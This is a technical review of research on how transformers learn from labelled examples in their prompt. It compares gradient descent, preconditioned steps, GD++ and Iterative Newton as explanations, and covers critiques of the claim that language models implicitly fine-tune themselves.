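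Deeper models did better than the construction. A model that applied one trained layer twice had a lower loss than two plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could explain its behaviour with a variant they call GD++, in which each layer also changes the inputs:

u ← u − γ Σᵢ uᵢ(uᵢ·u)

This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where the examples vary most, which evens out the curvature of the loss. A direction with curvature λ ends up with curvature λ(1 − γλ)². For γ = 0.1, close to the learned value with 25 examples per prompt, curvatures of 5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.81. This speeds up gradient descent in narrow valleys like the one in the first section. The correction also depends on the examples in the current prompt, so the network uses some curvature information from its context. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) cites other evidence that transformers can run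 Newton-type methods, such as Iterative Newton.

GD++ still matched the trained model almost perfectly when the model had five layers with separate weights, but only after the researchers tuned a rate and a γ for each layer. Averaging the learned and constructed weights now raised the loss. The evidence that deeper models implement GD++ therefore comes more from their behaviour than from their weights.

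### Why a trained layer rescales directions

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, asked what the training objective itself favours. They assumed Gaussian inputs that may vary more in some directions than in others, and they found the weights that minimise a single linear layer's average loss over random problems. These weights perform one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent, where a matrix A replaces the single rate η:

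w₁ = A × (1/N) Σᵢ vᵢuᵢ

In a direction where the inputs have variance λ, A multiplies the gradient by

1 / ( λ(N + 1)/N + S/N )

where S is the sum of the variances in all directions. With very many examples this approaches 1/λ, so the layer takes larger steps in directions where the inputs vary little and the loss is flat. With few examples, the S/N term limits this correction, because a short prompt gives a noisy picture of the true rule.

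For example, suppose the inputs have variances of 1, 1, 1, 1/4 and 1/16, the values Ahn and colleagues used in their experiments. With 20 examples, the formula gives a multiplier of about 0.82 for a variance of 1 and 4.3 for a variance of 1/16. The second multiplier is about five times the first, whereas with unlimited examples it would be 16 times the first.

The rescaling resembles Newton's method, except that A is fixed across prompts and reflects the typical training prompt. For a single variable with variance 1 and two examples per prompt, the formula gives a rate of 0.5. On the two-example problem above, a layer with this rate would overshoot to a weight of 2.5, because inputs of 1 and 2 are larger than average and make the loss more curved. Newton's method would use a rate of 0.4 and reach the correct weight of 2. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026)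 reports that Bordelon and colleagues showed that extra layers help when the spread of the inputs differs between prompts, since no fixed A then suits every prompt and several smaller steps work better.

Training does not always reach the minimum of its objective, but Ahn and colleagues note that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that gradient descent reaches it for a single linear layer.

The theory is weaker for deeper models. Ahn and colleagues show by construction that L layers can take L preconditioned steps. They prove only that some weights of this kind make the gradient of the training loss zero or arbitrarily close to zero. Such weights need not be the best, and the researchers prove that there can be several such points. In their experiments with three-layer models, five-dimensional inputs and 20 examples, however, the training loss fell almost to zero and the matrix in every layer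 approached a multiple of the inverse covariance, which undoes the uneven spread of the inputs. The matrices did not move closer to plain gradient descent during training. When a further experiment also let the layers transform their inputs, the trained model combined preconditioning with GD++ and took smaller steps in the early layers than in the later ones.

### Putting the softmax back

Language models use softmax attention, which cannot give an example a negative weight. The linear construction needs negative weights for examples whose inputs point away from the new one. An attention layer can run several attention computations, called heads, side by side. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a softmax layer with one head could not match gradient descent, and that adding a second head closed much of the gap. Layer normalisation, which rescales activations and is also standard in language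 models, made the match worse.

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, worked out what the second head does. They trained one-layer softmax models from random starting weights on prompts with 40 noisy examples and five-dimensional inputs. With one head, the model learned to average the labels, giving more weight to examples whose inputs were similar to the new one, and then rescale the result. Statisticians call this kernel regression. With two heads, one gave more weight to similar examples and the other to dissimilar ones, and the model subtracted the second result from the first.

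For a small number s, eˢ − e⁻ˢ is close to 2s, so the difference between two softmax heads behaves much like linear attention. The trained heads multiplied the match scores by about 0.13, which kept the exponents small, and multiplied their outputs by about 3.5, so the learning rate was about 2 × 0.13 × 3.5, or 0.9. Models with four heads learned nearly the same predictor. When the inputs varied more in some directions than in others, the models learned a preconditioned step, as they had with linear attention.

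Softmax attention also has the advantage that its weights always sum to one, so the trained models worked on longer prompts than they had seen in training. Linear attention has to divide by the number of examples, and a layer with this number fixed in its weights does poorly when the prompt length changes.

The prompt format also matters, because the constructions put an input and its label in the same token, while text keeps them separate. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer model learned to copy each label next to its input in the first layer and take a gradient step in the second, so it matched one gradient step instead of two. It needed about ten times as much training, and the researchers could train it only with softmax in the first layer.

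### Classification and kernel gradient descent

A language model chooses its next token from a fixed set, which makes its task closer to classification than to regression. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) extended the construction to classification in *Softmax > Linear*. They placed several hidden class centres on a sphere and labelled each point with the class of its nearest centre. The model had to classify a new point using the labelled points in its prompt.

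They first proved that a linear layer can take one gradient step on the usual classification loss. For softmax attention, they proved that one layer can take a step of *kernel gradient descent*. This method describes each input by a set of features, chosen so that two inputs have similar features when they are close together, and takes an ordinary gradient step on weights for those features. From a start at zero, the score for each class comes out as

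score = r × Σᵢ aᵢ, summed over the examples in that class, with aᵢ proportional to exp(s uᵢ·u*)

where s sets how quickly an example's influence falls with distance and r sets the overall scale. The proof requires inputs of length one. The softmax makes all the aᵢ sum to one, which has the same effect as lowering the learning rate when many examples lie near the new point. A linear layer has no counterpart to either this adjustment or s.

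The researchers then trained both kinds of layer on prompts with five classes, 100 examples and five dimensions. The linear layer closely matched an ordinary gradient step. The softmax layer matched the kernel step, and the two had nearly equal losses and probabilities for the correct class across 512 prompts. In some runs, the softmax layer instead learned to rule out the classes of the most distant examples.

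Softmax attention performed better than linear attention on the harder versions of this task. The researchers tested whether this came from its distance scale, s, or its adaptive learning rate. A kernel step with a well-chosen s but a fixed learning rate was almost as accurate as the trained softmax layer, though less confident when it was right. A softmax layer with a poorly chosen fixed s gained little from its adaptive rate. Most of the accuracy therefore came from choosing the right distance scale in training.

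It is debatable how much the term "gradient descent" adds here. The formula for the class scores is a vote in which nearer examples count more. Apart from the type of label, it is the same formula that He and colleagues found in their single-head model and contrasted with gradient descent. For one layer starting from zero, the vote and gradient descent are the same calculation, so no experiment on that layer can decide between them. Von Oswald and colleagues recognise this equivalence but argue that the difference appears in deeper models, which can correct the remaining errors layer by layer, as the table for the two-example problem shows.

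### Several layers, and other algorithms

Some of the newer work therefore looks at repeated steps. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, found a construction in which softmax gives an exact step without a second head. Each label is +1 or −1, and the loss is the average of exp(−w·zᵢ), where zᵢ is the input multiplied by its label. Dividing the negative gradient by the loss itself gives

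Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(−w·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−w·zⱼ)

This is a softmax average with −w as the query. The examples that the current w classifies worst count most in the average. Each layer adds a multiple of this average to w, which the network stores in a separate token, so L layers perform exactly L steps of *normalised* gradient descent.

Zhang and Cao also proved that training finds such a layer under fairly specific conditions. They trained one layer to imitate a plain gradient descent step, with Gaussian inputs and many examples per prompt, and then applied the trained layer repeatedly. Their analysis shows that training from their starting point changes only two numbers in the layer, and that any positive values of these give a normalised step. This makes it less surprising that the layer learned normalised steps from plain gradient descent, a result they find notable.

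For regression, *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a proof by Gatmiry and colleagues about *looped* transformers, which apply the same layer several times. The best looped linear model takes one preconditioned gradient step per loop, with a preconditioner close to the inverse covariance. That analysis did not show any benefit over a single step, but *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) proves that two or more loops eventually reach a lower loss than one layer can.

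Training can also lead to something other than gradient descent. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, studied a two-layer linear-attention model that included layer normalisation. To fit a line directly, without repeated steps, a network must divide the covariance of inputs and labels by the variance of the inputs. Attention only multiplies and adds, but layer normalisation divides, and Hagiwara gave weights that use it for this purpose. In the two-example problem, the covariance is 0.5 and the variance 0.25, so the slope is 2 and the prediction at 3 is exactly 6, with no intermediate values of 1, 1.5 and 1.75. (The construction itself is only approximate and needs many more than two examples.)

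Hagiwara then trained such a model and found that it mainly used the direct calculation. The experiment somewhat favoured this outcome, since the training target was the exact least-squares answer and a penalty pushed unneeded weights towards zero. But it shows that the algorithm depends on the network's components, and real language models include layer normalisation.

Transformers also include feedforward blocks, which transform each token separately between attention layers. Raj and Reddy argue that early layers build up a summary of the examples, and the feedforward blocks use it to select which information later layers gather. If the hidden weights follow a Gaussian distribution, the first results don't change what is worth measuring next, so one wide layer does as well as several narrow ones. Deeper models do better when the weights have a tree-like structure, because finding the right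 branch first makes later measurements more useful. Trained models matched these predictions, and Raj and Reddy confirmed by intervening on the attention keys that the summary controlled what later layers gathered. These models solved regression problems from labelled examples in a single forward pass, but they used earlier results to select later measurements instead of repeating a fixed gradient step.

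## Do trained transformers learn something closer to Newton's method?

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a 12-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention on linear regression. Its predictions improved from layer to layer far faster than gradient descent would, and about as fast as *Iterative Newton*, which uses curvature. They concluded that transformers learn something closer to Newton's method than to gradient descent. Like the work on gradient descent in attention layers, this study is about fitting hidden weights to labelled examples, not choosing the next point to try.

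### Inverting a matrix by multiplication

For examples with inputs uᵢ and labels vᵢ, the weights with the smallest squared error are

w = S⁻¹ Σᵢ vᵢuᵢ, with S = Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ

Each term uᵢuᵢᵀ is an outer product, the table of all products between pairs of entries of uᵢ. With one input variable, S is the sum of the squared inputs, and applying S⁻¹ means dividing by that sum. With several variables, S⁻¹ is a matrix inverse. Linear attention cannot divide, but *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) points out that gradient descent performs the division implicitly, through repeated multiplication and addition.

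Iterative Newton also uses only multiplication and addition, but it gets there sooner. It keeps an estimate M of the inverse and updates it by

M(k+1) = 2M(k) − M(k) S M(k)

The weights after k iterations are M(k) Σᵢ vᵢuᵢ. In the two-example regression (inputs 1 and 2, labels 2 and 4), S = 5 and Σᵢ vᵢuᵢ = 10, so M should reach 0.2 and the weight should reach 2. If M starts at 0.1, its next value is 0.2 − 0.1 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.15. The table compares these iterations with gradient descent at a rate of 0.2, counted from its first step so that both methods start from a weight of 1.

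| Iteration | M | Weight, Iterative Newton | Error left | Weight, gradient descent | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 25% | 1.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 1.875 | 6.25% | 1.75 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.1992 | 1.992 | 0.39% | 1.875 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0.199997 | 1.99997 | 0.0015% | 1.9375 | 3.1% |

The relative error is 1 − SM, and putting the update into this expression gives

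1 − S(2M − MSM) = (1 − SM)²

Each iteration therefore squares the error, while a gradient step only halves it. The weights from Iterative Newton match those from gradient descent at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With several variables, k iterations still give the same weights as 2ᵏ gradient steps, provided M starts as a multiple of the identity matrix.

The difference is greatest in flat directions. Suppose 99% of the error in some direction remains at the start and each gradient step removes 1% of what is left. Gradient descent then needs about 460 steps to bring the error below 1%, while iterative Newton needs nine. In general, the number of iterations grows as κ log(1/ε) for gradient descent and as log κ + log log(1/ε) for iterative Newton, where ε is the error allowed and κ, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

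Iterative Newton is named after Newton's method for solving equations, which gives this update when applied to 1/M = S. A textbook Newton step on the squared error would reach the weight of 2 at once, but it needs the inverse of S, which Iterative Newton is still computing. A whole run of Iterative Newton therefore amounts to one textbook step, and neither is a Newton-style step on an unknown function.

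### Three iterations per layer

Fu and colleagues trained a network from scratch on regression alone, using the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with eight attention heads per layer. Each prompt had up to 40 examples, with 20-dimensional inputs and noiseless labels from a random linear rule. The network had to predict each label from the examples before it.

To find out what each layer could already predict, the researchers froze the network and trained a new linear readout for every layer. They then listed each layer's prediction errors after one example, two examples and so on, and did the same for each iteration of a candidate algorithm. They used the cosine between the two lists to measure similarity, and matched each layer to the iteration with the highest average cosine. A second measure, which compared the weight vectors implied by the predictions, showed the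 same trends.

Layer 3 best matched the 2nd iteration of Iterative Newton, and layer 9 best matched the 20th, an average of three iterations per layer. Later layers hardly changed, because both the network and the algorithm had come close to the least-squares answer. Layer 9 best matched about 900 steps of gradient descent, and the number of matching steps grew exponentially with depth. Each Newton iteration is equivalent to twice as many gradient steps as the one before, so the linear growth in Newton iterations and the exponential growth in gradient steps are largely the same finding.

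In another experiment, the inputs had a variance of 100 in ten directions and 1 in the other ten, and the directions changed with every prompt. The transformer still matched Iterative Newton after 21 iterations, as before, while gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge. Because the directions changed, no fixed rescaling of the kind Ahn and colleagues studied could have evened out the curvature. But the two variances stayed the same, so the test doesn't show whether the network can adapt to amounts of curvature absent from training.

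An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads examples one at a time with limited memory, made much larger errors than the transformer after the same training. Predictions read from its first layer were as accurate as those read from its last.

Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k iterations of Newton's method. Three layers prepare the first M, each iteration takes one layer, and five layers turn the result into a prediction. The activations' width must be proportional to the number of input variables, which fits an experiment where only networks of width 32 or 64 could solve the 20-variable problem. But the proof replaces softmax with ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, and lets every position attend to later ones, so it covers a different network from the one they trained. It also gives one iteration per layer, whereas they measured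 three.

### Newton's method for classification

In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) distinguish "Newton's iteration", which inverts a matrix, from "Newton's method", which minimises a function. They constructed transformers that implement both.

The inversion needs only linear attention. Two layers with two heads each can carry out one iteration on any square matrix, and one layer is enough if the matrix is symmetric, as S always is. Solving a regression problem with T iterations takes T + 3 layers.

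Their harder case was logistic regression, where each label vᵢ is +1 or −1 and the loss to minimise is

(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−vᵢ w·uᵢ)) + (μ/2)|w|²

The last term, with a positive μ, keeps the weights small. The curvature of this loss changes with w, so a single Newton step does not reach the minimum and the network must repeat the whole procedure. In the construction, feedforward blocks approximate the probability of an error on each example, and attention combines these into a gradient and a Hessian. Further layers invert the Hessian with k rounds of Newton's iteration. The network then computes a step size that is smaller when w is far from the minimum, which prevents the divergence that full Newton steps can cause.

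One such step takes 11 + 2k layers. Zhang and Cao needed only one layer for a normalised gradient step on a similar loss, but Newton's method takes very few steps once it is close to the minimum. The main requirement is width. Giannou and colleagues prove an upper bound on the required width that grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error allowed in each step, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 16. Narrower networks may work.

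They also trained transformers on logistic regression with five variables and 26 examples. The construction uses about 13 layers for one step, but the trained transformers got closer to the minimum in a few layers than that would suggest. The training target was the solution that Newton's method produces, so good predictions show that the network learned to produce that solution, but not which method it uses. The small number of layers it needed suggests that it does not follow the construction.

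Giannou and colleagues trained linear-attention models with one to six layers on linear regression. The models' predictions fell between those of Iterative Newton and a third-order version that cubes the error at each iteration. The researchers attribute this to how fast the highest power of S grows in the formula for M. Each iteration of Iterative Newton roughly doubles that power, whereas a linear-attention layer can triple it.

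By this count, one linear attention layer cannot match the pace that Fu and colleagues measured, because three iterations multiply the highest power by about eight. Softmax and feedforward blocks do not have this limit, but a layer that used them to cover three iterations at once would be doing different arithmetic from Iterative Newton.

### What a matching curve can establish

Fu and colleagues claim only that Transformers approximate some fast method of this kind that uses curvature. They write that "we do not claim that Transformers specifically implement Iterative Newton". The quasi-Newton method BFGS also showed a steady trend across layers.

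Their appendix also has results for conjugate gradient, which combines each new gradient with earlier search directions and never inverts a matrix.

| Layer | Closest Iterative Newton iteration | Similarity | Closest conjugate gradient step | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 | 0.937 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.923 | 2 | 0.923 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.927 | 4 | 0.930 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.954 | 7 | 0.957 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.980 | 12 to 18 | 0.982 |

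Conjugate gradient matches the transformer's errors at least as closely as Newton's method does in every row. Fu and colleagues count it as a worse explanation because the number of matching steps roughly doubles from one layer to the next instead of growing steadily. Their argument assumes that each layer performs about the same number of steps, but training does not require this, since every layer has its own weights.

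High similarities are also easier to get than they may seem. Fewer than 20 examples cannot determine 20 unknown weights, and every method that reaches the least-squares answer makes the same errors on these short prompts. These errors are much larger than those on longer prompts, so they dominate the cosine similarity. This helps explain why gradient descent scored 0.957 overall, against 0.991 for Iterative Newton, even though it is supposedly not the algorithm the transformer learned.

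The comparison also used a single fixed learning rate for gradient descent, although a network can learn a different rate for each layer. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 5 in one direction and 1 in another. A gradient step at rate 1/5 removes all the error in the first direction, and a step at rate 1 then removes all the error in the second. Iterative Newton, starting from M = 0.2 times the identity, still has 64% of the error in the second direction after one iteration and needs five iterations to bring it below 0.1%. Gradient descent is faster here only because its rates match these two curvatures, but a network trained on a narrow range of problems could learn similarly well-matched rates.

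Fu and colleagues reply on theoretical grounds that methods using only gradients cannot achieve the log log(1/ε) rate. This limit applies to the hardest problems in a class as the allowed error shrinks towards zero. The measured curves show average errors on familiar problems over about six layers, which is too little to establish a rate in that sense.

Even if a log log rate were proven, several algorithms could explain it. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov et al., 2024) proves that GD++, the variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs, can converge at the same rate as Iterative Newton. Fu and colleagues take this as support for the Newton interpretation, because GD++ implicitly approximates the matrix inverse. But the result also means that the kind of network von Oswald and colleagues described could produce the curve that seemed to be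 evidence against gradient descent.

### Testing the solver on unfamiliar problems

A general algorithm should also work on problems unlike those in training. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested this with softmax transformers of up to 64 layers, on problems with 20 examples and five variables. As the models got deeper, their accuracy at first rose faster than gradient descent's, as Fu and colleagues had found, but then it stalled. Models with 32 and 64 layers both had a mean squared error of around 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent kept improving until it reached the limit of the computer's number format, where its error was almost a million times smaller.

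Liu and colleagues then gave a 12-layer transformer labels ten times larger than in training, and its squared error grew by a factor of about 100 million. The squared error of gradient descent with a fixed number of steps, Iterative Newton or exact least squares would grow only by a factor of 100, because their predictions would also be ten times larger.

Part of the trouble is that transformers struggle to multiply precisely. Liu and colleagues proved that a single-head softmax attention layer cannot square every number exactly, and eight-layer transformers trained only to multiply still had a mean squared error of 10⁻⁶. By contrast, when they trained linear-attention and convolutional models to carry out one gradient step very precisely and then applied the models repeatedly, the error fell to about 10⁻¹³.

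Fu and colleagues had already noticed that progress slowed in their transformers' last layers, and suggested that training does little to reward precision once the error is small. That could explain the stall. The failure on larger labels is harder to explain if the transformer learned a general solver, though a network that approximates an algorithm only over the range of numbers in its training data might fail in the same way.

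In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) changed the directions of the inputs instead of the size of the labels. They trained GPT-2-style models on 20-dimensional inputs that all lay in one ten-dimensional subspace, then tested them on inputs from the ten perpendicular directions. Least squares does equally well on both sets of inputs, but the transformers did well only on the directions they had trained on. Even on those directions, once the examples outnumbered the dimensions, their error was several orders of magnitude above that of least squares.

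Hill and colleagues conclude that least squares, gradient descent and similar rules cannot explain what these models do. But their experiment is also consistent with a narrower explanation. Because the training inputs had no component in the perpendicular directions, the network never learned to encode those directions properly, and later layers may have run a reasonable solver on distorted inputs. Hill and colleagues did rule out one simple version of this explanation, in which the network ignores the unfamiliar directions and applies least squares to the rest.

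Other evidence suggests that equally accurate networks can differ internally. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, altered examples in a prompt to force a chosen wrong prediction. These alterations transferred poorly between larger transformers trained from different random starts, and between transformers and least squares.

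### Reading the rule from the weights

*Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, though only for linear attention. The researchers trained a transformer to fill in the missing block of a matrix, a task that includes linear regression as a special case. One head per layer was enough, and the learned matrices were so close to diagonal that three numbers described each layer. The researchers wrote the layers out as an explicit algorithm and compared its intermediate results with the network's activations. The mean squared difference was below 0.0006 after every layer.

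The algorithm was GD++, which evens out the spread of the inputs layer by layer as it takes gradient steps. Suppose the inputs are ten times as spread out in one direction as in another. With the constants from Lutz and colleagues' proof, this ratio falls over eight layers to 6.7, 4.5, 3.0, 2.1, 1.5, 1.2, 1.04 and 1.002. At first it drops by about a third per layer. Once it is near 1, each layer roughly squares the amount by which it exceeds 1, as each step of Iterative Newton does to the error. The trained network's constants were two to three times larger than those in the proof, so the proven rate does not strictly apply to it.

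Von Oswald and colleagues had described this rule as gradient descent with a correction for curvature. Lutz and colleagues consider it closer to Newton–Schulz, another name for Iterative Newton, partly because nothing in the training refers to hidden weights for the network to update. The two groups agree on the arithmetic, so the choice between gradient descent and Newton's method is partly about naming.

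## Do models trained on text learn from labelled examples by gradient descent?

Training a network only on regression problems directly rewards it for learning a regression algorithm. Language models are trained on ordinary text, yet they also become able to learn a task from labelled examples. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that language models also do this by gradient descent. They described a GPT model as a "meta-optimizer" that computes updates from the examples in its prompt and applies them to itself during the forward pass.

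Dai and colleagues meant something equivalent to *fine-tuning*, which is further training that changes the language model's own weights. This goes further than the claim by von Oswald and colleagues that linear attention in small transformers improves a small linear model that exists only in the activations.

### Attention written as a weight update

Suppose gradient descent trains a linear layer with starting weights W₀ on inputs uᵢ. The total change to the weights is

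ΔW = Σᵢ eᵢuᵢᵀ

where eᵢ is the error signal for example i, meaning the gradient of the loss at the layer's output multiplied by minus the learning rate. For a new input x, the layer's output changes by Σᵢ eᵢ(uᵢ·x). This has the form of linear attention, as before, with the error signals as values.

Dai and colleagues ran the argument in the other direction. They dropped the softmax from a GPT model's attention and split the result into a part from the new question and a part from the examples before it:

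output ≈ W₀q + Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (W₀ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the keys and values of the example tokens, and W₀ now stands for the effect of attention when the prompt has no examples. The examples act like a change to W₀. Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients" because they take the place of the error signals.

The algebra holds for linear attention, but calling the values error signals assumes what has to be shown. An error signal measures how wrong a prediction was. The values in a GPT model are activations multiplied by a matrix, and the derivation doesn't connect them to any prediction or loss. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the values did hold the remaining errors, so the sum there was a real gradient.

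### Four comparisons with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, using six text classification datasets, most of them about sentiment. In one condition, the model saw up to 32 labelled examples in its prompt. In the other, they fine-tuned it on the same examples in the same order, with one step per example, changing only the matrices that produce keys and values. They then compared both versions with the original model answering without examples.

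| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that the prompt examples also made | 86% | 89% | None given |
| Cosine between the two changes in attention output | 0.19 | 0.23 | About 0 for a random change |
| Similarity of attention within the question to the fine-tuned model's | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 to the original model's |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.19 | 0.21 | About 0 for random attention |

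The first row, which looks like the best evidence, lacks a baseline. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the smaller model with examples in its prompt made 92% of the corrections that fine-tuning made. It also classified 93% of all the sentences correctly, so an unrelated method with the same accuracy could have made about as many of those corrections.

The accuracies suggest that fine-tuning and learning from examples in the prompt are not equivalent. On SST-2, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 73.9%, while examples in the prompt raised it to 92.7%, almost 19 points higher.

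As a further test, Dai and colleagues added a version of momentum, a standard aid to gradient descent, to the attention layers of a new 350-million-parameter model. Its average accuracy on six in-context tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the change adds a running average of earlier values to each output, which favours recent text. Such a bias is already known to help language models, as they note, so the gain could be explained without any gradient descent.

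### What an untrained model scores

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and added a missing baseline, a model with random weights. Such a model cannot learn from examples in its prompt, so any similarity it shows to fine-tuning must come from something else.

They also corrected a flaw in the second measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled each attention output to length one before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look alike. Let z be the output without examples, and let z + r and z + r′ be the outputs after two random changes at right angles to z and to each other, each with squared length 3|z|². Both new outputs are twice as long as z, so after scaling, the two differences point along r − z and r′ − z. They share the −z, and their cosine is

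|z|² / (2|z| × 2|z|) = 1/4

So pure noise can score 0.25, more than either of Dai and colleagues' models. Without the scaling, the average over six datasets fell from 0.19 to 0.10. Deutch and colleagues also changed the attention measure to compare changes in attention instead of attention itself. The corrected scores below are averages over the five datasets for which they report all three models.

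| Model | Change in attention output | Change in attention within the question |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings and normalisation, the rest random | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Entirely random | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Training makes no difference on the first measure. The trained model does better on average on the second, but most of its lead over the untrained model comes from one dataset. Deutch and colleagues say that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, which fits the results on the first measure better than those on the second.

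Their other objection is that a forward pass can't, in general, apply the ordinary fine-tuning update to its early layers. Fine-tuning computes the gradient for an early layer backwards from the model's final output, so the update depends on all the later layers. In a forward pass, an early layer can use only the results of the layers before it.

Deutch and colleagues tried a variant without this problem. It turns each layer's output into a guess at the next token and updates that layer on the error in that guess. Similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for the changes in attention output, and from 0.27 to 0.34 for the changes in attention. Both similarities are still low, and the variant makes larger updates, which might account for some of the rise.

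### Example order and output distributions

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointed out that two hypotheses had become mixed up. The first is that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on a given task, and the second is that training on natural text produces such weights. The constructions prove only the first.

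They looked for signs of von Oswald and colleagues' constructed weights in LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. At that size, the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, and the value matrix about 75%. LLaMA's matrices had far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence against the construction, because a change of coordinates can fill a sparse matrix with non-zero numbers without changing the calculation. A better objection is that the construction's weights depend on the number of examples, although softmax attention avoids this problem.

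The next test used the order of the examples, which does not affect gradient descent on a whole batch. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news stories from the AGNews dataset in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more than after fine-tuning, and the same was true for Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

Deutch and colleagues replied that gradient descent also depends on order if it takes the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues' version did. Shen and colleagues had tested such variants, including batches of a single example, and still found the prompted model more sensitive to order. But they fine-tuned for up to 200 passes, measured every 20 passes, and found that order mattered less as training went on. Dai and colleagues made only one pass, when order should matter most, so the test doesn't show whether the prompted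 model is more sensitive than their version.

Finally, Shen and colleagues directly compared the outputs of fine-tuned and prompted models on four datasets, with one to eight examples. They fine-tuned either all of LLaMA-7B or only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, then counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens the fine-tuned and prompted models shared. This overlap was consistently smaller than the overlap between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. The gap was about as large in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, as in LLaMA-7B.

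Some of this gap probably comes from fine-tuning a large model on very little data. The fine-tuned model got 42% of AGNews and 49% of SST-2 right with eight examples, and 69% and 75% with 512. Fine-tuned models also overlapped little with one another when their learning rates and training times differed, so fine-tuning is a poor standard for testing whether another method is doing the same thing.

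These studies make it unlikely that a model trained on text does anything close to ordinary fine-tuning on itself. They provide less evidence about gradient descent on a small model held in the activations, because updating a stored value matrix is a different operation. Deutch and colleagues stress this distinction.

### Moving the prompt into the weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) found an exact weight update for the feedforward block that follows attention. It does not require dropping the softmax.

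Let a be the vector that attention passes on for the final token when the prompt has no examples, and let a + d be the vector it passes on with them. The feedforward block begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix W. To get the same result without the examples, W needs a change ΔW such that

(W + ΔW)a = W(a + d)

This means that ΔW a must equal Wd. One solution is

ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

because multiplying it by a gives Wd × (aᵀa)/|a|², and aᵀa is |a|². The rest of the block then receives the same numbers as before and produces the same output. The change has *rank one*, the lowest a non-zero matrix can have, since it is a single column multiplied by a single row. Standard transformer blocks also add a itself to their output through a skip connection, and adding d to the block's final bias takes care of that.

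For instance, let W be the single row (1, 1) and a be (1, 2), so Wa = 3. Suppose the examples change the vector to (3, 1), so the result becomes 4. Then d = (2, −1), Wd = 1 and |a|² = 5, so ΔW = (0.2, 0.4). The new weights (1.2, 1.4) applied to the old vector also give 1.2 + 2.8 = 4.

The derivation assumes only that a is not zero. It holds whether the labels are right, wrong or missing, and whether or not the network has been trained. If a meaningless prompt changed the vector to (0, 7) instead, ΔW would be (0.8, 1.6), and the weights (1.8, 2.6) would give the required 7. Because the formula fits every prompt, it is not evidence that the model learned from a particular one.

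The solution isn't unique either. In the first case, a change of (1, 0) gives the weights (2, 1) and also produces 4. The formula contains a, which depends on the question, so each new question needs its own ΔW, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all questions.

Dherin and colleagues nevertheless describe the updates as a form of gradient descent. As the prompt grows by one token at a time, the equivalent weights move from W₀ to W₁, W₂ and so on. For each step they define a loss

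Lᵢ(W) = trace(ΔᵢᵀW)

where Δᵢ is the step just taken, divided by minus the learning rate. The gradient of this loss is Δᵢ, so a gradient step reproduces the move. But the same trick works for any sequence of numbers. A weight that wanders from 5 to 7 to 4 is doing gradient descent at rate 1, first on the loss −2w and then on 3w. These losses come from the moves themselves, have no minimum and need not involve the labels. To show that the model reduces a loss in the usual sense, someone would have to define the loss from the examples beforehand and check that it falls.

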